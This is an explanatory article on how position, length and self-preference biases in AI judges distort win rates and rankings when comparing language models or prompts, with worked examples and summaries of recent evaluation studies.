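# How a biased AI judge distorts comparisons between models and prompts

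## What an AI judge measures and what a comparison claims

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades or compares text from other language models. Researchers use judges to find out which of two models answers better. Developers use them to decide which of two prompts to keep. A prompt here is the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's question. The models or prompts being compared are called candidates.

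Many AI judges favour longer answers, the answer they read first, or writing that resembles their own. Bias injection happens when such a preference affects the results of a comparison, so that a candidate can gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its quality. People who build tests for judges also use the phrase for deliberately inserting a misleading cue into an answer or its surroundings to see whether the verdict changes, as in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) and *BiasScope* (2026). The unintended kind is the one that distorts research findings, because nobody put it there and the final score doesn't show it.

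### Why models grade models

A computer can check some outputs mechanically, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. No such check exists for a letter of condolence or an explanation of a tenancy agreement, where many different answers would be acceptable. The older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an output shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these measures do poorly on stories and instructional texts because they capture little beyond surface overlap. Expert readers catch what the measures miss, but they are slow, expensive and not always consistent.

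An AI judge reads the whole answer, can follow written criteria and give reasons, and costs very little. Han and Kim's study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) collected 60,000 verdicts from five judges and cost about 157 dollars. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists flexibility and scale among the strengths of model graders. Its list of weaknesses includes verdicts that vary from run to run and the need to calibrate against human graders.

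### How a comparison runs

Suppose a public library wants to choose between two prompts, A and B, for the assistant that answers readers' questions on its website. The staff collect 200 real questions and run each one through both prompts. A judge grades the answers, and the staff choose the prompt with the better total grade. They have to test both prompts on the same questions because otherwise one might get easier questions.

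An AI judge can grade answers in several ways. In pairwise judging, the judge sees both answers to a question and picks the better one or calls a tie. Suppose a library user asks whether she can renew a book that someone else has reserved. Prompt A produces "No, please return it by Friday." Prompt B produces the same refusal and explains how to reserve the book again. The judge picks B. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a score or a pass/fail label. For example, it gives A's answer 6 out of 10 and, in a separate call, gives B's answer 8.

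Rubric-based judging adds written criteria and score definitions. The library might define 3 as "correct, and tells the reader what to do next", 2 as "correct, with no next step" and 1 as "wrong", so A's reply earns a 2. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that the judge is answering a multiple-choice question, because it must pick the description that best fits the text. Some evaluators mix the formats. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, does this in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work. It uses pass/fail rubric items to check whether a model followed its instructions and reached the right conclusions, and it judges analytical quality and presentation by comparing pairs of submissions from different models.

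Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of candidates grows. Six models make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190. It also requires a second answer, and RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* gives this as one reason to score answers individually in some open-ended work. Individual scoring scales better, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) warns that it may miss a subtle difference between two answers and that the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

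The usual summary of a pairwise comparison is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a candidate wins, with a tie worth half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

If B wins 104 of the library's 200 questions, ties 30 and loses 66, its win rate is (104 + 15) ÷ 200 = 59.5%, and A's is 40.5%. A win rate of 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Counting a tie as half a win is a convention, and it affects the result. If ties are excluded, B wins 104 of 170, or 61%. Pointwise scores can be compared by subtracting one average from the other, or converted to wins and losses by assuming that the answer with the higher score wins that question.

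With more than two candidates, researchers often turn the pairwise results into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each candidate a positive strength *s* and sets the chance that candidate *i* beats candidate *j* at *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Researchers then find the strengths that best fit the verdicts. Han and Kim ranked nine language models this way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judges that compares models' work in pairs on 220 knowledge-work tasks, with results on the closely related Elo scale used in chess.

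### What the win rate estimates

The library's 59.5% win rate for B estimates *p*, the probability that this particular judge prefers B on a question of this kind. The staff want to know whether readers, or a librarian who knows the lending rules, would prefer B. The claim "B is better" is therefore about π, the probability that people prefer B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that only a perfect judge guarantees that *p* and π are equal. For any other judge, the gap depends on its sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and its specificity (the share of bad answers it fails).

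Someone also has to decide what the evaluation should measure. Fiedler separates preference evaluation, which measures which answer people like better, from accuracy evaluation, which measures how often a candidate is right. The two can give different results, since readers may well like a warm and confident answer that gets the lending rules wrong.

A product team may instead want to change what users do. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) took 183 headline changes from the archive of the news site Upworthy and had a judge rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings were precise, but even after correcting for noise, the judge's rating of a change explained only about 2% of the variation in its effect on clicks. The judge may have rated clarity well, but clarity wasn't what drove the clicks.

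Han and Kim measured how much *p* and π can differ in an ordinary comparison of models. They took 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and had five judges decide each contest again, with the replies shown in both orders. Human votes placed the model Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine. Two of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are later models from the same company, placed it fourth. Nine models form 36 pairs, and the two judges closest to the voters ordered two of those pairs differently from the human ranking. GPT-6 Luna, the judge furthest from the voters, ordered 15 differently, but it ran with reasoning turned off, which may be why. The votes record what users liked, so they don't settle whether the voters or the judges were right. Han and Kim allow that the larger judges may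 have given more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but they cannot test this with their data.

Verdicts alone cannot show whether an AI judge is rewarding quality or presentation. Suppose B's answers are longer than A's and B wins 60% of the time. B may be better, or the judge may prefer longer answers, and the verdicts would look the same in either case. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) calls quality and the judge's taste in presentation "perfectly confounded" in comparison data. Separating them requires an assumption from outside that data, which a few trusted labels can help check.

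### Noise and bias

Some of the difference between an observed win rate and the true rate is noise. A different set of 200 questions would give the library a slightly different figure, and many judges change some of their verdicts when given the same pair again. These errors fall on both sides of the true rate and average out. Their typical size, the standard error, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. For the library it is about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 66%. Four times as many questions would halve the interval's width.

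A judge's bias favors the same side in every batch, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. Suppose readers prefer B 48% of the time, but the judge prefers it 54% of the time because it likes B's longer replies. If the judge picks B on exactly 54 of 100 questions, the confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64% and still includes the true 48%. At the same rate on 10,000 questions, the interval runs from about 53% to 55%, which excludes the true figure and leaves the staff confident in the wrong prompt.

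In Schultzberg's example, a fairly accurate judge makes a true improvement of 2.0 points look like a decline of 0.25 points because it recognises good answers from the new version three percentage points less often than good answers from the old one. Adding tasks only narrows the error bars around the wrong figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 1,000 random splits of real data, the confidence interval around the raw win rate never contained the true value for some pairings of judge and model. For other pairings, the judge's errors happened to offset one another and the raw interval performed very well, but this doesn't help a researcher who can't tell which case applies.

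Both kinds of error appear in Han and Kim's contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the human preference reliably on 22 of 23 pairs of models. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight of those pairs, so these judges were less noisy than the voters. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to recover the human preference on eight pairs and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. On those pairs, the judge's win rate was either on the opposite side of 50% from the human win rate or too close to 50% for the samples to show which model the judge preferred.

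A judge can be consistent and still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun but heavily favoured one of the two answer positions.

### MT-Bench and the first measurements

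The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues that made AI judges standard introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. They built it because existing benchmarks could not distinguish the chat models that users liked from the base models they were built on. Six models answered the questions. 58 human labellers, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On answers to the first part, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

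That comparison did much to make AI judges accepted, but its 85% agreement figure excludes the many verdicts that were ties or that flipped when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement falls to 66%, compared with 63% between humans. Agreement also depended on how far apart the models were, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs. Comparisons between two versions of one prompt are usually closely matched.

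The same paper reported the judge preferences that later research has focused on. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. When the verdict changed, the judge had mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, so the answers were longer but had no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the longer version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

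Self-preference was harder to establish, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to determine whether the judges showed it. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

Evaluation by AI judges has since become routine. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found it in under 1% of text-generation papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against human judgments.

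## How judge error becomes error in a comparison

Someone who skips that check may assume the comparison is still fair because the judge makes mistakes for every candidate. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, points out that teams who use one fixed judge to compare software versions rely on this assumption but rarely state it. Whether it is true depends on the judge's error rates, and the arithmetic is simplest when the judge only passes or fails each answer.

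### From single mistakes to a pass rate

Suppose the library's judge labels each answer correct or incorrect, and a librarian reading the same answers would find a share θ of them correct. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it labels correct. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it labels incorrect.

The passes therefore include the correct answers that the judge recognises, which make up θ × q₁ of the total, and the incorrect answers that slip through, which make up (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀). Adding them gives the pass rate that the judge would report over a very large number of questions:

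p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to find whether a judge's score is too high or too low. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. The error changes direction because a weak candidate gives many wrong answers that the judge can pass by mistake, while a strong one gives many right answers that it can fail. In the extreme case, a judge that passes every answer gives every candidate a score of 100%.

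Collecting the terms that contain θ gives a more useful form:

p = Jθ + (1 − q₀), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

J is known as Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. If the judge's error rates stay the same, each one-percentage-point rise in a candidate's true accuracy raises its judged pass rate by J points.

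### When both candidates face the same error rates

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for prompts A and B, the constant 1 − q₀ disappears when the staff subtract one pass rate from the other:

p(A) − p(B) = J × (θ(A) − θ(B))

Suppose 70% of A's answers and 66% of B's are correct, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, so J is 0.8. The judge will mark 66.0% of A's answers and 62.8% of B's as correct. Both scores are too low, and the true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.2, but A is still ahead. As long as J is above zero, error that is the same for both prompts can't reverse their ranking.

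Judge error makes the difference between two prompts harder to detect. The number of questions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the measured gap, so a judge with a J of 0.8 needs about one and a half times as many questions as a perfect judge, and one with a J of 0.4 needs about six times as many. A mediocre judge can still rank two prompts correctly if there are enough questions and its errors don't depend on which prompt produced the answer.

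### When the error rates differ

Now suppose B's replies are longer and sound more complete, and the judge misses more of their mistakes. The judge's specificity is still 0.9 for A but only 0.7 for B.

| Case | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.660 |
| Prompt B, same error rates as A | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.628 |
| Prompt B, lower specificity | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.696 |

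The judge now puts B 3.6 points ahead, and the staff keep the worse prompt. This is differential bias, and Li gives an exact expression for its effect. Taking A as the baseline,

judged gap (B − A) = J(A) × true gap + differential part

The differential part is the difference in sensitivity multiplied by B's true accuracy, plus the difference in the rate of false passes multiplied by B's share of incorrect answers. For the library, the true gap contributes 0.8 × (−4) = −3.2 points. The rate of false passes is 20 percentage points higher for B, and 34% of B's answers are incorrect, which adds 0.2 × 34 = 6.8 points. The total is +3.6 points.

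The order flips when the differential part favours the worse candidate and is larger than J times the true gap. In this example, any specificity for B below about 0.81 is enough, so it doesn't have to fall as far as 0.7. The same arithmetic applies to Schultzberg's example, in which a real improvement of 2.0 points looked like a decline. The improvement adds 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.7 points, and the three-point loss of sensitivity, applied to the 65% of new answers that are good, takes away 1.95.

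Schultzberg also proves that the differential part can never be larger than the difference in sensitivity or the difference in specificity, whichever is greater. If neither differs by more than 3 points and J is 0.85, the judge's bias can't reverse a true gap of more than about 3.5 points. It can still reverse a smaller gap, because the judge may favour one candidate's style just as strongly when the two candidates are close in quality.

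Reversals of this kind occur with real judges, as Fiedler observed on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Errors can also cancel by luck, so an accurate gap doesn't show that the judge is reliable. In Fiedler's test on law questions, the judge Mistral Large estimated two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%. The true figures were 33% and 31%, yet the judged gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6. J was below 0.2 for both models, so shared error alone would have reduced the gap to less than half a point.

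### Why a high overall accuracy is not enough

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with trusted labels across all the answers they checked. That agreement rate combines answers from every candidate, so it can be high even when the judge's error rate differs between candidates.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured scorer error in a study of how prompts change a model's behaviour. Six models answered 180 questions about made-up cities, films and scientists. Follow-up prompts then asked the model to reconsider or pressed it for a confident answer, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time, but its false alarm rate ranged from 3% under one prompt to 33% under another. Those rates came from small counts,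 and a statistical test could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

A check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. Using the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. Using the reference rater's labels, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The reference rater was also a language model, so the study measures disagreement between two automatic raters and can't establish that the scorer was wrong.

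Crayton traces the algebra to epidemiology, where researchers in the 1950s worked out what happens when a diagnostic test makes different errors in the groups being compared. A check of an AI judge should therefore include answers from both candidates and report the errors for each separately.

### How often error rates differ

The most direct measurements come from tasks where success can be checked without a judge. Li used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real software issues and the project's own tests show whether each fix works. Three judges read the fixes made by 35 agents on 250 issues without seeing the test results. Li then compared the judges' scores with the test results for 20 pairs of successive versions, which made 60 comparisons.

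In 32 of the 60, the differential part was detectably different from zero. A simulated judge whose errors depended only on the issue and on whether the fix worked would produce such a result about 1% of the time. GPT-6 Sol, for example, passed 2% of the failed fixes from one agent and 69% of those from another. All three judges passed more failed fixes from the more capable agents, even when Li compared agents on the same issues. This may be because a strong agent's failures look more like successes, but Li didn't test this.

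On average, the differential part favoured the newer version by 6.8 points. Shrinkage from the judges' low J offset much of that, leaving the judged improvement 2.8 points too large. No comparison produced a statistically confident reversal. Eleven of the 60 estimates had the wrong sign, but a judge with shared error rates would have produced about as many from noise and from differences in which issues the agents solved. False confidence was more common than reversal, with eight comparisons in which the judged improvement was statistically confident but the improvement measured by the tests was not. For one change to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was 9.6 points when judged by GPT-6 Sol, while the tests showed a drop of 0.4 points.

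A confident reversal did occur on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark checks whether the customer's records end up in the correct state. GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that check, but GPT-6 Sol judged it 17.8 points better. Part of the reason is that the written policy forbids using a software tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times in a typical successful conversation, while GPT-4o rarely did. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of successful Claude conversations, but never when it rejected successful GPT-4o conversations.

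The judge's verdict was defensible, since it was instructed to assess whether the agent followed the policy, whereas the benchmark's own check ignores the rule. Apparent judge error can therefore be a disagreement about what counts as success. If one candidate has the habit that the judge penalises, this disagreement distorts the comparison in the same way as an error would.

The judge's error rates can also differ between candidates when it treats both identically on every question. Suppose the judge is reliable on opening hours and unreliable on overdue fines. If prompt B makes most of its mistakes on fines and prompt A makes most of its on opening hours, the judge will miss more of B's mistakes. Li separated this effect of the task mix from errors tied to the agent itself. The agent effect was larger, averaging 6.4 points in size, compared with 3.5 for the task mix.

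A judge can also distort a comparison by making the same mistakes as some of the models it marks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to mark those of many others, so a model that made the same mistake as the judge received credit for it. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understate that of stronger ones. Some of this would happen even if the judge's error rates were the same for every model, because a judge with a J below 1 brings all scores closer together. But the inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own provider or family, which equal error rates can't explain.

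Researchers can also create unequal error rates by changing the judge partway through a project. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 question-and-answer pairs under several set-ups. Giving the judge more detailed instructions lowered its leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points, though the judges' accuracy rarely changed much. If the library scored prompt A last spring and scores prompt B with a new judge today, the difference between the scores may come mostly from the change of judge.

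### The same problem in pairwise judging

Fiedler notes that the pass/formula for pass/fail judgments also applies to a pairwise judge, with θ replaced by π, the share of questions on which people prefer B. Sensitivity is then the share of those questions on which the judge also picks B, and specificity is the share of the other questions on which it picks A. If the two are equal and above one half, the judged win rate moves towards 50% but stays on the correct side. If they are unequal, the judge's errors favour one candidate. For example, a judge that agrees with people on 80% of the questions where they prefer B and 70% of those where they prefer A turns B's true win rate of 48% into 54%.

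For rankings of many candidates, the Bradley–Terry model makes it possible to give each judge preference its own term. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) writes the model in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning:

log-odds that A beats B = a(A) − a(B)

*a* is the logarithm of a candidate's strength. In the library's pairwise test, B won 104 questions and lost 66, so ignoring ties, the model puts B's *a* above A's by ln(104 ÷ 66) = 0.45. The model has no term for a judge's preference for long answers, so anything that helps a candidate win comparisons counts as strength.

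Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, extend the model with terms for the judge's preferences. When the judge sees A first,

log-odds that A beats B = a(A) − a(B) + γ + β × (length of A − length of B) + λ(A) − λ(B)

The position term, γ, is positive if the judge favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second. It affects both candidates equally if each appears first equally often. Otherwise, it benefits the one that appears more often in the favoured position. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have included display order in such models since the 1970s. *DSArena* (2026) uses a position term for human judgements too, in a leaderboard that ranks data-science agents by users' choices.

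The length term, β, measures how much the judge's log-odds of preferring an answer rise when that answer is one unit longer, usually a standard deviation. Showing the answers in both orders does not remove this effect, because the long answer is still long. Suppose β is 0.16 and each of B's replies is two standard deviations longer than A's. Length then accounts for 0.32 of B's 0.45 lead in log-odds. The remaining 0.13 corresponds to a win rate of 53%, compared with the 61% the staff observed without ties.

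The affinity term, λ, is the bonus the judge gives a particular candidate, such as a model from its own family. If every member of the family receives the same bonus, it cancels when the judge compares two members, so their order doesn't change. But every member gains an advantage over candidates outside the family.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that, for a fixed feature such as wordiness, the estimate from the ordinary model, which leaves these terms out, converges to quality plus bias as comparisons accumulate. More comparisons therefore don't remove the bias, and a worse candidate ranks above a better one whenever the bias favors it by more than the difference in quality.

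The same paper tested this on sets of 30 answers, five of them fully correct, with wordiness assigned independently of correctness. When a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the judge, on average only half of the correct answers ranked in the top five, even though it judged every pair in both orders. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, all five correct answers ranked in the top five. Bias changes a ranking only where it exceeds the differences in quality, and the bias of these two judges did not.

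Adding a term for a bias to the statistical model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. If the model raises the estimated quality of every wordy answer by some amount and lowers the wordiness coefficient to match, its predictions for every comparison stay the same. The verdicts therefore can't show which estimates are right, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Position bias can be separated from quality by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders, because this changes their positions but not their quality.

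### Estimates from MT-Bench

Katoch and colleagues fitted their extended model to MT-Bench, the set of two-part questions introduced in 2023. They combined GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers with its scores for single answers, and weighted both equally. For single scores, the model also accounts for question difficulty and judge strictness. The last column below shows each estimate as a win rate between two otherwise equal answers.

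| Judge preference | Estimate (log-odds) | 95% interval as printed | Resulting win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% for the answer shown first |
| Length, per standard deviation | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% for the longer answer |
| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | none given | 60% for the family's answer |

Katoch and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favoured the second answer, but the printed interval for the effect of position includes zero, which doesn't support this. The interval is probably a misprint, because an upper limit of −0.076 would put the estimate exactly in the middle. With that limit, the preference for the second answer would be statistically clear.

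The length estimate has stronger statistical support, since its interval excludes zero, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 rewards length, in the paper's words, "irrespective of content quality". The statistical model gives each candidate one overall ability and doesn't separately measure the quality of each answer. If a candidate's longer answers also tended to be its better ones, some of the +0.163 reflects quality.

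Affinity is the largest estimate and the hardest to interpret. It raises the same difficulty as wordiness, because a model's family never changes. If GPT-4 supplied all the verdicts, OpenAI's models may have done well because GPT-4 favours them or because they were better, and the comparisons fit both explanations equally well. The fitting method still produces an estimate because it penalises large coefficients. Verdicts from judges in other families would help, because readers could then compare how OpenAI's models do under an OpenAI judge and under the others. The paper reports that the effect of position varied between judges, but it describes its pairwise data as GPT-4's and doesn't say which other judges contributed.

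The direction of the correction is also unclear. A positive affinity means that the judge gave its own family extra wins, so removing it should lower that family's estimated ability. According to the caption of the paper's figure, however, models affiliated with the provider receive the largest upward corrections, and the others move down. Corrections for position and length could push affiliated models up, but they would have to outweigh an affinity more than twice the size of either coefficient, and the paper doesn't show that they do. Until this conflict is resolved, readers can't use the figure to tell which models GPT-4's preferences helped.

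The ordinary and corrected rankings ordered about one pair of models in ten differently, which gives a Kendall τ of 0.80 on a scale from −1 (disagreement on every pair) to 1 (agreement on every pair). The choice of statistical model therefore affects the ranking, but this result doesn't establish which ranking is closer to what people prefer. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated such corrected abilities at scale. Their evidence that the correction improves accuracy comes from simulations of 30 models whose true order was known. The corrected statistical model recovered that order better in almost all settings. When the schedule of comparisons was uneven, rankings by ordinary win rate stopped improving well short of the true order.

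## Position preference and swapping the order

Showing a judge the same two replies in both orders separates its position preference from the quality of the replies, so researchers can measure the preference directly. They use several measures, and the ranking of judges can depend on which one they use.

### Flip rate, consistency and the first slot's win rate

Suppose the judge compares the replies to all 200 questions twice, once in each order, and must always pick a winner. On 160 questions it picks the same reply both times. On 30 it picks whichever reply comes first, and on 10 whichever comes second.

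The flip rate is the share of questions on which the verdict changes, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Position consistency is the share on which the verdict stays the same, here 80%. The first slot's win rate is the share of verdicts that favor the reply in the first slot, here 220 of 400, or 55%. This differs from one half by 0.05, and the difference would be 0 for a judge with no preference for either slot.

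Two judges with the same flip rate can have very different first-slot win rates. The first slot would have won 50% of the verdicts if the 40 flips had split evenly between the slots, and 60% if all 40 had favoured the first slot. The flip rate measures how often verdicts depend on the order, while the distance of the first-slot win rate from 50% measures how far the judge leans towards one slot overall. When the judge must pick a winner, that distance can't be more than half the flip rate.

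Some flips have nothing to do with position, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If swapping the order flipped 10% of verdicts, that would be strong evidence of position preference in Haiku but weak evidence in Sonnet, so researchers need the rerun rate for comparison.

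### Fixed, randomised and unbalanced order

The extended Bradley–Terry model represents the judge's position preference as a term γ, which is added to the log-odds that the first answer wins. Suppose γ is 0.8 and one model is better than another by 0.4 on the log-odds scale. When the better model comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, a win rate of 76.9%. When it comes second, they are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, a win rate of 40.1%. Its overall win rate therefore depends on how often it comes first.

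| How often the better model comes first | Its win rate |
|---|---|
| Always | 76.9% |
| 80% of the time | 69.5% |
| Half the time | 58.5% |
| 20% of the time | 47.5% |
| Never | 40.1% |

The better model would win 59.9% of the time if the judge had no position preference. Putting each model first equally often brings the result close to that figure. If the better model comes first on fewer than about 27% of the questions, it loses the overall comparison.

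If one candidate always comes first, the result is reversed whenever the slot effect favours the worse candidate by more than the true difference. A slot effect of 0.8 is large. Katoch and colleagues estimated an effect about a fifth of that size for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. But two versions of a prompt are often nearly equal, so even a small effect can reverse the result. A prompt that would win 52.5% of the time without a slot effect would win only 48.4% if it always appeared in the slot that GPT-4 disfavoured.

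A fixed order does less damage when many candidates face the same baseline and the baseline always comes first. If the judge's position preference shifts every candidate's log-odds of winning by the same amount, their win rates against the baseline are wrong, but their ranking is still right.

Choosing the order at random for each question gives the better model an average win rate of 58.5%. In a single run of 200 questions, the better model will usually come first on somewhat more or fewer than 100 by chance, which typically moves its win rate by about 1.3 points. Alternating the order, so that each model comes first on exactly 100 questions, avoids this without extra judge calls.

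Even if each model goes first exactly half the time, the better model's measured win rate is 58.5%, below the true 59.9%. *DIAL* proves that averaging the two orders always pulls a win rate towards 50% but never past it, so the better model stays ahead. The pull grows with the slot effect. If the effect were 2.0 instead of 0.8, the same model would win only 54.2% of the time. Averaging the two log-odds instead of the two win rates recovers the true advantage, since (1.2 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.4. This is exact only if the slot effect is the same on every question.

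If a researcher has verdicts from only one order, no calculation can separate a model's advantage from the slot effect. A first-shown model that wins 76.9% of the time could have an advantage of 0.4 and a slot effect of 0.8, or an advantage of 1.2 and no slot effect. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this and confirm it on simulated data. Their estimate of the slot effect stayed wrong with one order and settled on the correct value with both.

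With three or more candidates, a researcher can estimate the slot effect without showing every pair in both orders, but has to plan the schedule. In a circular schedule, for example, A always comes before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the candidates' strengths and leaves 3γ, three times the slot effect. *DIAL* generalises this into a rule for checking whether a schedule is good enough.

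Some published benchmarks also have unbalanced orders. RewardBench consists of pairs in which people have already marked one answer as better. Norman and colleagues report that its standard loading program for judges that write out their verdicts always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. They randomised the order before using the benchmark. PandaLM, another benchmark of paired answers, also came with a one-sided order.

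*DIAL* tested how much this matters with real judges. It took the five most order-sensitive of its 21 judges, kept all their verdicts from one order and discarded 95% of those from the other. A ranking model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human votes, while a model with a slot term for each judge remained stable.

### Evidence from 2023 to 2026

Researchers started swapping the order of answers because Zheng and colleagues found position bias in AI judges in 2023, but the judges in that study are now several generations old.

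*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of position preference, with 15 judges, about 40 candidate models and more than 150,000 verdicts. The judges compared each candidate's answers with those of a fixed opponent, in both orders, on questions from MT-Bench and the software benchmark DevBench. Position consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

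Random variation could not explain most of the flips, because the more capable judges usually repeated their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. Claude 3 Haiku is an extreme case. On DevBench it gave its most common verdict in 90% of repeated trials, yet only 23% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, and it strongly favoured whichever answer came second.

The direction of the preference also changed with the task. Shi and colleagues scored it from −1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 moved from 0.02 to −0.13. A correction estimated on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another. Showing three answers at once reduced consistency more for weaker judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 70% to 34%, while GPT-4o's fell from 76% to 68%.

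Shi and colleagues found that the difference in quality between the two answers strongly affected consistency, while the length of the prompt had very little effect. The log-odds model predicts the first result, because a slot effect of 0.8 can flip a verdict only when the judge's preference between the answers is weaker than 0.8.

Part of the relationship between consistency and the quality gap, however, comes from how they measured quality. They defined a candidate's quality gap as the distance between its win rate and 50%, using the judge's own verdicts and counting each flip as half a win. A candidate whose comparisons flip 40% of the time can't have a win rate above 80% or below 20%, so low consistency limits how large the measured gap can be.

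*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) offers better support because it used search results whose relevance had already been graded. Judges gave inconsistent verdicts on about 24% to over 45% of pairs when the order was swapped, and did so more often when the two results had closer grades.

Smaller judges had particularly high flip rates. On 1,120 pairs of answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent 25% of the time, Qwen3-4B 44% and Llama3-8B 76%.

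In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published the broadest comparison of recent judges. They ran 21 models from nine providers on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders, and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. For 17 of the judges, they also measured flip rates and repeatability on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs with objectively correct labels. They set randomness to zero and switched off or limited most models' built-in reasoning, so a judge that reasons at length could behave differently.

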